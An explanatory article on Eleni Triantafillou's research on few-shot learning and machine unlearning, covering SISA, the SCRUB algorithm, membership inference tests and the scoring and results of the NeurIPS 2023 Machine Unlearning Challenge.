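# Eleni Triantafillou on machine unlearning and how to evaluate it

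## Who is Eleni Triantafillou, and what is machine unlearning?

Eleni Triantafillou is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind in London. Since 2023, much of her published work has dealt with machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it. The early research grew out of European privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people ask a company to delete their data. Liu (2024) notes in the overview *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that the drafters did not have machine learning in mind. A company can easily delete a person's photograph from a database, but how to remove its influence from a neural network trained on it is a research problem.

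Triantafillou received her PhD from the University of Toronto in 2021, with Raquel Urtasun and Richard Zemel as advisers, and joined Google Brain in London the same year. Brain later became part of Google DeepMind. Her web page gives her title as senior research scientist. The position paper *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, April 2026) still lists her at Google DeepMind. Nearly all her publications are joint work.

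### Few-shot learning and Meta-Dataset

Before unlearning, Triantafillou worked on few-shot learning, which is close to the opposite problem. It involves teaching a classifier new categories from a handful of labelled examples. For instance, the classifier might be given three photographs of each of five bird species and then have to name the species in new photographs. The model first trains on many other categories, in the hope that it develops a general ability to learn new ones. Researchers then test the method on hundreds of these small tasks and average the results.

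By 2019 most groups in the field reported results on the same two image collections. Omniglot holds 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 examples of each, and *mini*-ImageNet holds 100 classes of photographs with 600 examples of each. In *Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) argued that both were nearly useless for telling good methods from mediocre ones. Nearly all recent methods scored very high on Omniglot, and models of similar capacity scored about the same on *mini*-ImageNet. The tasks also unrealistically gave every class the same number of examples, and the test classes always came from the same collection as the training classes.

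Their replacement, presented at the ICLR conference in 2020, combined ten existing datasets: ImageNet, Omniglot, aircraft, birds, textures, Quick Draw sketches, fungi, flowers, traffic signs and MSCOCO, a collection of everyday objects. Traffic signs and MSCOCO were used only for testing. Each task drew on a single dataset. For most datasets, a task had a random number of classes, from 5 up to 50 or the total in the dataset if that was smaller. The number of labelled images also varied, up to 500 per task, with more for common classes than for rare ones. For ImageNet, the group also used the hierarchy of categories, so that some tasks involved closely related classes and others quite different ones.

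On this wider test, a hybrid the group had designed had the best average rank of the seven methods, but a simple baseline, which trains an ordinary classifier and then adjusts it on the new examples, came third. When trained only on ImageNet, the baseline reached about 67% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 49% for the hybrid. Training on many datasets instead of ImageNet alone gave large gains on Omniglot, Quick Draw and aircraft, but mostly no gain elsewhere. Some methods outperformed the others with very few examples per class and then levelled off, while others started lower and kept improving. A benchmark with one fixed number of examples could not have shown this difference.

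According to the paper's statement of contributions, Triantafillou developed the core of the project and led most of the writing. Other researchers kept using the benchmark, and the version in *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) has thirteen datasets, including the later additions MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Triantafillou presents her move to unlearning as a continuation of this earlier work. Her keynote at CoLLAs 2024, a conference on lifelong learning, was titled *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?* (Triantafillou, 2024). She began with a "dream" of systems that adapt faster and faster to new tasks, and cited Meta-Dataset as part of that effort. Lifelong learning researchers normally treat forgetting as a defect, which they call "catastrophic forgetting", but she argued that some forgetting is useful or necessary. As models grow, retraining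 them costs more, and their training data become more likely to change because a licence expires, someone finds mislabelled or poisoned examples, or a person wants their pictures removed. She therefore updated the dream to include rapid removal as well as rapid addition. Her biography on the organisers' page of the Unlearning Challenge similarly describes research on updating models "in both directions".

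### What machine unlearning means

An example from *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (Pedregosa and Triantafillou, 2023), a post on Google's research blog, helps explain the basic terms. A company trains a classifier to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people later ask the company to delete their data. The classifier trained on all the photographs is the *original model*. The photographs of the people who asked for deletion form the *forget set*, and the other training photographs form the *retain set*. Training a new classifier from scratch on only the retain set would produce the *retrained model*, the usual reference for perfect forgetting.

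Erasing the photographs from the company's disks doesn't remove their influence on the classifier's weights, the millions of numbers that training has adjusted, and an outsider can sometimes detect that influence. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave several reasons why nobody can simply subtract it. Training proceeds in small steps, each starting from where the last one ended, so a photograph used early on has some effect on every later update. Training also involves a lot of chance, because the software picks batches of photographs in random order. And the known techniques for tracing a prediction back to particular training examples require a lot of computation and do not readily give an example's effect on the weights of a deep network.

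The retrained model avoids all this, but large models take a great deal of time and computing power to train. Deletion requests also keep arriving, so a company that retrained from scratch after each one might have to retrain continually.

Suppose one of the people who asked for deletion is a 34-year-old with a fairly typical face. A classifier retrained without her photograph will probably still put her in the right age group, because it has learned from thousands of other faces, so successful unlearning should leave that answer unchanged. In the 2026 position paper, Triantafillou and colleagues stress that the definition targets only the *additional* knowledge gained by training on the forget set. A typical photograph may add almost none, while an odd one may add a lot. If someone had labelled the 34-year-old as 70, for example, only a model trained on that photograph would be likely to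 answer 70. They now propose to call this kind of removal "untraining" and to keep "unlearning" for the harder job of removing a whole concept or behaviour given a few examples of it. The literature has used "unlearning" for both.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same photographs give slightly different classifiers. It therefore makes no sense to require an unlearned model to match one particular retrained model number for number. Instead, we compare the distribution of models that unlearning could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce, where a distribution describes how likely each possible model is. Unlearning is *exact* when the two distributions are identical, which means that for any set of possible models, unlearning is as likely as retraining to produce a model in that set.

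The only known way to do this for deep networks is to retrain something, but Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to retrain less. Their method, SISA (for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), splits the training data into portions called shards and trains one model on each independently. All the models vote on each age estimate. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's photograph. With 20 shards, a single request means reprocessing about a twentieth of the data. The company also adds each shard's data to training in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last copy made before the photograph was added. For a single request, slicing helps less than sharding, reducing retraining by at most a factor of 1.5 on average.

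The method's appeal is that, in Liu's phrase, "the algorithm is the proof". Nobody has to test for leftover influence, because the other models were never trained on the photograph. The remaining questions are how much computation the method takes and how accurate it is.

This approach can reduce accuracy considerably. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues sped up deletion 4.63 times on a dataset of shopping records (8 requests) and 2.45 times on images of house numbers (18 requests), while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's top five, fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each class. In a test on a smaller image dataset, starting from a model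 already trained on other, public data recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The savings also shrink as requests pile up. If the company collects K requests and handles them together, with N training examples in S shards, the expected number of examples to process again is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that a given shard contains at least one of the photographs. With 20 shards, it is 5% for one request, 64% for twenty and 95% for sixty, which fits the sharding paper's finding that sharding stops helping once requests exceed about three times the number of shards. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues point out in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) that in the worst case the forget set touches every shard, and even a clever system then takes as much computation as naive retraining.

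Bourtoule and colleagues responded to this by citing published figures from Google, which suggested that real deletion requests concern about one data point in a million. But for a collection of a billion photographs, that is still a thousand requests, and a thousand requests in one batch would hit all 20 shards. The researchers also suggested putting data from people who are likely to ask for deletion into separate shards, but warned that this could make the model's predictions less fair if those people come mostly from groups it already treats badly.

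*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the original model and tries to make the distributions close, rather than identical, with less computation. In her keynote, Triantafillou listed some of the simplest methods: training a little longer on the retain set so that the forget set's influence fades; running training in reverse on the forget set to raise the model's error there; or training on the forget set with random wrong labels. SCRUB, an algorithm she co-authored, is a more elaborate method of this kind. These methods can be much faster than retraining, and are often more accurate than a committee of small models. Most have no mathematical guarantee, though guarantees exist for simpler models, called convex models, and for some deep networks under narrow conditions.

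Training differently from the start might avoid the problem. Differential privacy is a set of techniques that limit how much any single example can affect a model. Pedregosa and Triantafillou describe it as a stronger goal than unlearning because it protects every example, not just the forget set. Bourtoule and colleagues rejected it as a route to exact unlearning because the limit is never zero, and a model on which no example had any effect could not learn at all. Both points are right, since the first is about how many examples are protected and the second is about how much influence each may keep.

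### How to tell whether it worked

Anyone who uses an approximate unlearning method has to check three things. *Forgetting quality* is how well the method removed the forget set's influence. *Utility* is how accurate the model still is, on the retain set and on new data. *Efficiency* is how much time or computation the unlearning took. These criteria involve trade-offs. Full retraining does well on the first two but badly on the third, while adding random noise to the weights removes influence quickly but ruins the model. Leaving the original model unchanged would score perfectly on utility and efficiency but would not remove any of the forget set's influence.

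Utility and efficiency have standard measures. On her keynote slide, Triantafillou put accuracy under utility, seconds under efficiency, and three question marks under forgetting quality.

One candidate, from privacy research, is the *membership inference attack*, in which someone who can query the age classifier tries to work out whether a certain photograph was in its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. So the attacker submits the photograph, checks the classifier's confidence in the correct age, and guesses "member" if it is unusually high. Real attacks can be far more sophisticated, but they use the same principle. If an attack succeeds after a person has asked for deletion, someone can still tell from the model that the person's photograph was in the training data, even though the company has erased the photograph itself.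 If unlearning has worked, the attacker should no longer be able to tell that the forget set was in the training data.

When Pedregosa and Triantafillou announced the challenge in June 2023, researchers were measuring unlearning in different ways. They wrote that some papers reported the model's accuracy on the forget set, others its distance from a fully retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack. If one group reported that its age classifier now got 60% of the deleted faces right, and another that attackers guessed wrong 45% of the time, readers couldn't tell which model had forgotten more. Even alone, the first figure means little unless readers know how many of those faces a retrained model would get right. Pedregosa and Triantafillou called the inconsistency and the lack of a standard protocol "a serious impediment to progress in the field" because researchers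 couldn't directly compare unlearning methods.

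## How does SCRUB make a trained network forget?

One reason to measure forgetting in several ways is that people want it for different purposes. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argued that each purpose needs its own definition of forgetting, and proposed an algorithm called SCRUB that was meant to work for all these purposes. The second author is Peter Triantafillou of the University of Warwick, and Eleni Triantafillou is the last author.

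### Three definitions of forgetting

Suppose the people who labelled the photographs for the age classifier overestimated the age of everyone with grey hair. The company puts those photographs in the forget set because it never wants the model to give those labels again. In this use, *removing biases*, the best result is the highest possible error on the forget set, measured against the bad labels.

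Or suppose the labellers mixed up two neighbouring age groups in some photographs, so the original model confuses those groups on new faces too. *Resolving confusion* means undoing that damage. The relevant measure is how often the unlearned model still mixes up the two groups on correctly labelled photographs.

In the *user privacy* case, the 34-year-old asks for her data to be deleted. A retrained model would probably still guess her age correctly, so a model that gets it badly wrong looks suspicious. The error on the forget set should rise only as high as the retrained model's error. An algorithm that always maximizes that error would work for the grey-haired photographs but could compromise her privacy.

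Kurmanji and colleagues also doubted that all unlearning should be defined as matching the retrained model. They cited earlier work showing that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly identical weights, so matching the retrained model's weights does not prove that a model has forgotten. Differing from one particular retrained model also does not prove that anything remains, since retraining with other settings can give a different model. They still used the retrained model's error as the target for privacy.

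### A student that disobeys its teacher

SCRUB, short for "SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound", uses two copies of the original model. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen. SCRUB updates the other, the student, to keep its outputs close to the teacher's on the retain set and make them differ on the forget set.

SCRUB measures disagreement with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For an image x, suppose the teacher gives class k the probability p_k and the student gives it q_k. The disagreement is

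d(x) = Σ p_k × log(p_k / q_k),

where the sum runs over all classes. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If there are two classes and the teacher answers 90% and 10%, d is about 0.37 when the student answers 50% and 50%, and about 1.76 when the student answers 10% and 90%.

The simplest plan would be to increase d on the forget set and do nothing else. When Kurmanji and colleagues tried this, the student did forget, but it also got worse on the retain set and on new images. The same weights handle every image, so a change that stops the student from recognising one dog is likely to affect other dogs too. The full objective therefore adds two terms that hold the student in place. Training tries to minimise

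α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average cross-entropy loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set).

The α term keeps the student close to the teacher on the retain set. Cross-entropy loss is small when a model gives the correct label a high probability, so the γ term keeps the student accurate on the retain set. The numbers α and γ set the weights of these two terms. Because the forget-set term has a minus sign, the total falls as the student disagrees more with the teacher on that set.

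Optimising everything at once made the loss swing back and forth, because the updates pulled the student towards the teacher on some images and away from it on others. SCRUB alternates instead:

1. Copy the original model's weights into the student.
2. Make one pass over the forget set, changing the student's weights to increase d. This is a *max-step*.
3. Make one pass over the retain set, changing the weights to reduce the α and γ terms. This is a *min-step*.
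4. Repeat the two passes a few times, then stop the max-steps and run additional min-steps to repair damage on the retain set.

SCRUB's results depend on the balance between max-steps and min-steps. With too few max-steps, the forget error rose and then fell again as the min-steps continued. Without the final min-steps, the researchers could not find a good balance between forgetting and retaining at any point in a longer run. They also had to lower the learning rate, the size of each update, as unlearning went on. The values of α and γ mattered less, since the retain error stayed low across combinations from 0.1 to 3. Removing the cross-entropy term slightly reduced accuracy, though it sometimes raised the forget error.

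### Rewinding

SCRUB aims for high error on the forget set, but that error is too high for privacy. A version called SCRUB+R saves a copy of the student after every pass and later goes back to the copy with the right amount of forgetting. The right amount is hard to determine, since retraining would reveal it but would also make unlearning unnecessary.

SCRUB+R estimates it from a validation set of images that the model never trained on, drawn from the same kind of data as the forget set. If the forget set contains only photographs of dogs, so does the validation set. After running SCRUB to the end, the researchers measure the student's error on these validation images. If it is 30%, they rewind to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to 30%.

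The reasoning is that by the end, the student has forgotten as much as it is going to, so it recognises new dogs because of what it knows from the retain set. A model that had never seen the forget set should do about as well on that set as the student does on new dogs, since those dogs would be new to it too. This depends on the forget and validation sets being well matched. If the deleted photographs are unusually blurry and the validation photographs are clear, the target error will be too low.

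### What the experiments found

Kurmanji and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and Lacuna-10, which contains the faces of ten celebrities. They tested two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, and ran each main experiment with three random seeds. In some experiments the forget set was a whole class, and in others it was 100 images from one class. They also made five-class versions, CIFAR-5 and Lacuna-5, with only 100 training images per class, because one competing method could not handle more data.

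SCRUB was the most consistent method for removing biases, but it did not always bring error on the forget set close to the maximum. When ResNet-18 had to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, SCRUB raised the error on those images (the forget error) from 0% to 70.3%, while test error rose only from 17.4% to 18.0%. NegGrad+, a simpler method from the same paper, runs ordinary training on the retain set and reversed training on the forget set. It reached a forget error of 53.7% and raised test error to 22.7%. On 100 celebrity photographs, SCRUB reached a forget error of only 4.7%, so the model still predicted about 95% of the labels it was meant to forget. NegGrad+ reached 13.0%, but again did more damage to test accuracy.

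The results were stronger for confusion. The researchers took CIFAR-5 and swapped labels between 50 images of one class and 50 of another. They measured interclass confusion test error, the share of test images from those two classes that the model assigns to any wrong class. With ResNet, it was 56.0% for the original model, 19.0% after SCRUB, 24.0% for the retrained model and 37.5% for the next best unlearning method. Three runs are too few to conclude that SCRUB beats retraining, and with All-CNN it did worse than retraining, at 26.0% against 19.0%. Beating retraining wouldn't mean more complete forgetting, because a student that SCRUB pushes away from a wrong label can learn something from the mislabelled image, which a retrained model never sees.

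SCRUB ran 5.3 to 7.8 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10, but only about 2 to 2.8 times faster on Lacuna-10. One earlier method, Fisher forgetting, was slower than retraining in every case.

### How forgetting too much gives an example away

To test privacy, the researchers used a simple membership inference attack. They trained a small classifier to tell forget-set images from new images of the same class using only the unlearned model's loss on each one, then tested it on images it had not seen. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier does no better than chance.

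These are the results for ResNet-18 after forgetting 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class:

| Model | Error on the forget set | Attack accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| SCRUB | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| SCRUB+R | 19.3% | 58.7% |
| Retrained model | 29.3% | 54.0% |

SCRUB made the attack more successful than it was before any unlearning. An attacker can identify the original model's training images because its loss on them is unusually low. After SCRUB, the loss on many of the deleted images is unusually high. The SCRUB model gets 72% of them wrong, while a network that had never seen them would get about 29% wrong. It also does worse on them than on new images of the same class. The attacker can therefore guess that the images with the worst predictions are the deleted ones.

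Rewinding removed more than half of the gap between the original and retrained models, but the result was imprecise. The forget error averaged 19.3%, ten points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the three runs. SCRUB+R can only choose among the copies it has saved, and it saved only a few in this experiment.

When the forget set was an entire class, SCRUB did not need to rewind, because a retrained model that has never seen the class misclassifies every image in it, so 100% is the correct error rate. In this case, the attack scored 52.2% on SCRUB, 49.3% on the retrained model and 71.1% on the original. Kurmanji and colleagues also adapted a much stronger attack, LiRA, to unlearning, and SCRUB+R resisted it better than the other methods they tried.

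### The limits of SCRUB

SCRUB has no theoretical guarantee, and Kurmanji and colleagues warned that this may make it unsuitable for some uses. They also found the optimisation unstable and difficult to tune, even with the alternating steps. The models and datasets were small, even for 2023. Their largest test used a network with almost 138 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. SCRUB could make it forget a whole class, but rewinding was less reliable when there were only a few images to forget. With ten images, the error was 40% after SCRUB+R and 19% for the retrained model. With twenty, it was 23% after SCRUB+R and 19.5% for the retrained model.

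Rewinding also cannot help if SCRUB forgets too little, because no earlier copy will have forgotten more. SCRUB may stop before it has forgotten enough because the researchers tune it to avoid harming accuracy.

Another problem is that a rewinding rule based on error doesn't account for how confident the model is in its right answers. When All-CNN had to forget 100 celebrity faces, the attack scored 59.0% on the original model, 57.7% after either version of SCRUB and 52.0% on the retrained model. SCRUB barely helped, even though its forget error of 0% almost matched the retrained model's 0.3%. Error only counts wrong answers, but the attack uses the loss, which also depends on that confidence.

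### Later methods

*f-SCRUB* (Bagheri, Karimian and Aminian, 2025) replaces the KL divergence, SCRUB's measure of disagreement, with other f-divergences, a family of measures that compare two probability distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. KL has no upper limit. If the teacher gives a class 90% and the student's probability for it falls towards zero, d keeps growing, so a max-step can keep increasing it long after the student's answer has changed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another f-divergence, cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. *f-FUM* (2026), which applies a similar method to models trained across many separate devices, uses it in the maximising step for this reason.

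Other work asked why the same algorithm succeeds on some forget sets and fails on others. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, with Eleni and Peter Triantafillou as joint senior authors, found two factors. One is *entanglement*, meaning how mixed together the forget and retain sets are in the network's internal representation of the images. Their score for it divides the spread of the images within each set by the distance between the sets' centres. The other is *memorization*, which they measured for each training example as

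(chance that a model trained on all the data gets the example right) − (chance that a model trained without it gets it right).

A typical face scores near zero, while the 34-year-old labelled as 70 might score close to one.

Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high values of each factor, and compared the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets. They subtracted each of the three differences from one and multiplied the results, so a perfect match scores 1. Every algorithm did worse as entanglement increased. Most also did worse as memorization increased, and with low-memorization images even the untouched original model did well. In contrast, methods that train on random wrong labels did best on highly memorized images and poorly on those with low memorization, where they produced more errors than retraining would.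 The researchers called this "overforgetting". The same mistake exposed the 100 images in the SCRUB experiment.

Their remedy, RUM, splits the forget set by memorization and unlearns the parts in turn. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.849 when all the images were unlearned at once and 0.937 when the low, medium and high groups were unlearned in order. Splitting the images at random lowered the score to 0.712, so the gain came from grouping them by memorization. Leaving the low group alone and using a different method for each of the other two raised the score to 0.965. But the researchers built this forget set from the 1,000 least memorized images, the 1,000 most memorized and 1,000 near the midpoint, so it divided more neatly than a real batch of deletion requests would.

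Estimating memorization scores directly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training many models with and without each example. Zhao and colleagues got similar gains from a substitute that takes less computation and is based on the model's confidence. Their evidence on entanglement was less direct, since they changed the forget set and kept the model the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) instead kept the data and the algorithm fixed and varied the model's entanglement. Unlearning did more collateral damage in the more entangled models.

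SCRUB changes weights throughout the network. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), with Triantafillou again as last author, studied *localized* unlearning, which changes only a small set of parameters that seem most responsible for the forget set. Drawing on research into where networks store memorized examples, they developed a new way to choose those parameters and an algorithm, DEL, that resets and then retrains them. In the version published in 2025, they reported that the selection method worked well with several existing unlearning algorithms, and that DEL balanced forgetting and accuracy better than earlier methods. Researchers still dispute whether good unlearning in language models depends on finding one particular set of parameters, or whether changing quite different sets can work equally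 well.

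## How did the NeurIPS 2023 challenge measure forgetting, and what did it find?

The experiments on SCRUB and its successors used several measures of forgetting, and a method could do well on one and badly on another. The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge, which Triantafillou co-led, set everyone the same task and gave each entry a single score. The organisers regarded the scoring as unsettled, writing in *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) that designing a metric is "as much a research project as the unlearning problem is itself".

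### The contest

For the challenge, the organisers built a working version of the age classifier by training a ResNet-18 network on CASIA-SURF, a collection of face photographs, to sort people into ten age groups. It classified 98.98% of the training photographs and 96.43% of the test photographs correctly. About 2% of the training photographs formed the forget set. Each person's photographs were either all in the forget set or all in the retain set, as they would be after a real deletion request. The forget-set photographs came only from the first two age groups, and the vast majority came from the most common one, so the contest tested a fairly narrow kind of request.

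Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, hosted the contest from 11 September to 30 November 2023. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, 1,338 people from 72 countries competed in 1,121 teams and made 1,923 submissions. Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs or the trained models. The organisers also kept their attacks secret so that nobody could design an algorithm to beat those particular attacks.

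Efficiency was pass-or-fail. Each algorithm had to run 512 times within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run. The organisers set this limit at roughly 20% of the time needed to retrain. A public leaderboard showed scores during the contest. For the final ranking, the organisers split the data into new retain and forget sets and rescored the entries.

### (ε, δ)-unlearning

Exact unlearning requires unlearning and retraining to produce identical distributions of models. The organisers needed a definition that allows for near misses, and they adapted one from differential privacy. For any set R of possible models, let P_retrain(R) be the chance that retraining produces a model in R, and P_unlearn(R) the chance that unlearning does. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every such set,

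P_retrain(R) ≤ e^ε × P_unlearn(R) + δ, and

P_unlearn(R) ≤ e^ε × P_retrain(R) + δ.

In words, no kind of model may be much more or less likely after unlearning than after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. Suppose δ is zero and ε is 0.5, so e^ε is about 1.65. If 10% of retrained classifiers are very confident about the 34-year-old's age, then between 6% and 16% of unlearned classifiers must be too. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

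Earlier versions of this definition had to hold for every dataset and forget set, but the organisers required it only for the one dataset and forget set being scored. A good result in the contest therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work on another deletion request. A model trained with differential privacy may satisfy the definition without any unlearning. If the training algorithm already limits the influence of any group of k examples to within ε and δ, a company can keep the model unchanged when it has to delete the photographs of up to k people (one each).

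### Is the retrained model the right standard?

Like Kurmanji and colleagues after them, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) doubted that resembling a retrained model proves forgetting. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, they pointed out that each training step uses only the average update from a small batch of examples, and that different batches can give almost the same average. A dishonest company could find every batch in its training records that contained the 34-year-old's photograph, swap in a batch without it that produces nearly the same step, and claim that its existing model came from training without her. They showed that this "forging" works on standard models and datasets, and concluded that a company can only prove unlearning by letting outsiders audit the procedure it ran.

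This is a serious problem for anyone who offers a finished model as evidence of deletion. It matters less for the contest, because the organisers ran every algorithm themselves hundreds of times and compared the resulting distributions.

Resemblance to a retrained model may not be necessary either. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network with random weights, which contains no information about the forget set but would fail a similarity test because it is very far from the retrained model. That network is useless, but a useful classifier retrained with other settings could fail the same test. Goel and colleagues would accept a match with any training procedure that uses only the retain set, whereas the contest allowed only the procedure that produced the original model.

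They also proved that two networks can have almost identical weights and similar test error but differ greatly in fairness and in how easily small changes to an image fool them. A test that looks at only a few aspects of a model's behaviour can therefore miss a large difference.

Triantafillou and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They don't claim that their definition or scoring method suits every application, and they suggest that simpler measures may be enough for some.

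Recent theory raises a different worry, that some algorithms cannot match the retrained model even in principle. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers models trained in several stages, as language models usually are, and unlearning methods that compute updates only from the forget set. The result of such unlearning depends on the order of the earlier stages, so a method that ignores the order cannot always match retraining. In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, the loss of accuracy on a set of school maths problems varied by more than 20% between orderings of the same stages. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, studied algorithms that receive only the model and the examples to forget. Different datasets can produce the same trained model, but retraining without the same examples can then produce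 very different models. An algorithm without access to the remaining data lacks the information to determine which one to match. Neither result rules out matching the retrained model in the contest, because entrants could use the retain set, and all the leading entries did. The limits are a bigger problem for a company that no longer has its training data.

### How the score worked

Comparing distributions over millions of weights is impractical, so the organisers compared the models' answers on the forget set:

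1. Run the unlearning algorithm N times and retrain N times, with different random seeds. In the contest, N was 512.
2. Show one forget-set photograph to all the models and record each model's confidence p in the correct age group, rescaled as log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Try many simple attacks that guess from this number whether a model is unlearned or retrained, and keep the most successful one.
4. Convert that attack's error rates into an estimate of ε for the photograph, and ε into points.
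5. Repeat for every photograph in the forget set. The average number of points is the forgetting quality, F.

There are two kinds of attack. A single-threshold attack assigns every value above a threshold to the group with the higher median. A double-threshold attack assigns every value between two thresholds to the group with the smaller spread. The second kind helps when unlearned and retrained models have the same typical confidence but different spreads, because no single threshold separates them well. Each photograph gets its own thresholds because some faces are harder than others for every model.

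The conversion to ε follows from the definition. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that the attack mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. Take R to be all the models that the attack labels "retrained". Retraining produces a model in R with probability 1 − FNR, and unlearning does so with probability FPR, so the first inequality becomes 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Solving for ε, and doing the same for the models labelled "unlearned", gives the estimate

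ε = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }.

Apart from sampling error, an attack gives only a lower bound on the true ε, so the organisers used the strongest attack they had. An attack they didn't try might still have given a larger value.

The organisers sort each photograph into a bin by its ε. Each bin is 0.5 wide and earns half the points of the one before. A photograph in bin n earns 2 / 2^n points, so an ε below 0.5 earns 1 point, an ε from 0.5 up to 1 earns 0.5, and so on through 13 bins. The bins stop at 6.5 because the smallest error rate above zero with 512 models is 1 in 512, which limits finite values of ε to about 6.2. If an attack separates the two groups perfectly, the organisers set ε to infinity.

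Finally, they multiplied F by the ratio of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test set.

If a forget set has just two photographs and δ is zero, the score is calculated as follows. On the first photograph, the best attack has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, so ε is the larger of log(0.9 / 0.2) = 1.50 and log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08. An ε of 2.08 falls in the fifth bin, so the photograph scores 2 / 2^5 = 0.0625 points. On the second, no attack does better than chance, so ε is 0 and the photograph scores 1 point. F is the mean of the two scores, 0.53125. If the accuracy ratios are 0.98 on the retain set and 0.95 on the test set, the final score is 0.53125 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.495.

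Reimplementing the score formula as printed in the 2024 findings paper would double every score, because the formula rounds ε / 0.5 down and so numbers the first bin 0. The paper's text numbers the bins from 1, and the organisers' specification lists 1 point for the first bin. The instructions released with Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues' *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition* refer users to that specification.

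Because F is an average over photographs, an algorithm that forgets half of them perfectly and leaves the other half completely exposed scores about 0.5, the same as one that leaves every photograph slightly exposed, in the second bin. The organisers considered using the worst photograph instead, but decided that this would be too pessimistic and would make many algorithms look alike. Their choice is reasonable for ranking algorithms, but someone whose photograph is in the exposed half would probably prefer the worst case.

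### What the entries did

Triantafillou and colleagues analysed seven of the top eight entries, leaving out the fifth-placed one because they couldn't reproduce it. Most entries first erased something and then repaired the damage by training on the retain set.

The erasing was often crude. The team called Seif added random noise to the weights of the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network. Kookmin reset 30% of the convolutional weights, Amnesiacs reset the first and last layers, and Sebastian reset all but the largest 1% of the weights. Fanchuan used the forget set directly. It first pushed the model towards giving every age group the same probability on those faces, then alternated between making the model's outputs for deleted and retained faces less alike and training normally on the retain set.

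Several of these entries beat the published methods on F and on the final score. The comparison included SCRUB, NegGrad+, training on random wrong labels, and a baseline that trains a little longer on the retain set. Sebastian had the best F but lost the most when the organisers adjusted for accuracy, which is not surprising for a method that discards nearly all the weights.

SCRUB showed the opposite pattern, with high accuracy on the retain and test sets but a low F. This result calls for some caution because SCRUB's best-scoring settings used one pass over the forget set and one over the retain set, without the additional repair passes that its designers had found important. The comparison also used plain SCRUB rather than SCRUB+R, the version meant for privacy. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that SCRUB can keep a model accurate while leaving its confidence on the deleted faces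 noticeably different from a retrained model's.

The contest score was also inconsistent with the most common measure in earlier papers, the *accuracy gap*, which is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Several methods with similar gaps had very different values of F. As in the SCRUB experiments, accuracy doesn't capture differences in confidence, and two models with the same accuracy can misclassify different faces. The baseline did badly on both measures. It classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, against 85.6% for the retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues describe this as the "lowest" gap, but their figures give a gap of eight percentage points, where zero is ideal.

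Some photographs were hard for every algorithm. When the researchers added up each photograph's ε over twelve methods, a few came close to the maximum total of about 72, while others were easy for all of them. But the methods, including Sebastian and Forget, the two with the best F, often disagreed about which photographs were hardest. The researchers didn't test whether memorization and entanglement, the two factors that Zhao and colleagues identified, explain the difficult cases.

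To see whether the methods would work on another dataset, the researchers tried them on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, with some people's writing as the forget set. Some leading entries still beat the published methods, with either their original settings or light tuning, but others didn't. Sebastian was by far the best with its original settings. After light tuning, a published method that trains on random wrong labels outperformed some of the contest entries. None of the settings the researchers tried worked well for Fanchuan, and part of Seif's method didn't apply because the team had written it for ten age groups.

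This second dataset was deliberately similar to the first in size and structure, and the network was again a ResNet-18. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) later tested seven high-ranking contest methods in a wider benchmark with 18 methods, five datasets and two architectures.

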